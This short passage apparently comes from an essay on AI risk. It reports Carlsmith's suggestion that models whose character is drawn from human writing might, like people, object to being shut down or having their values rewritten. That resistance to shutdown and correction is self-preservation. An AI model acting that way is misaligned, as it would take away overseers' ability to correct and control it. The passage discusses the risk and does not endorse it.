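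Human-like motives could even make an AI less safe. Carlsmith also considers that models may be more like us than we tend to assume, because developers derive the assistant's character from human writing. People generally don't let others shut them down or rewrite their values, and a model that learned its character from people might object to both.
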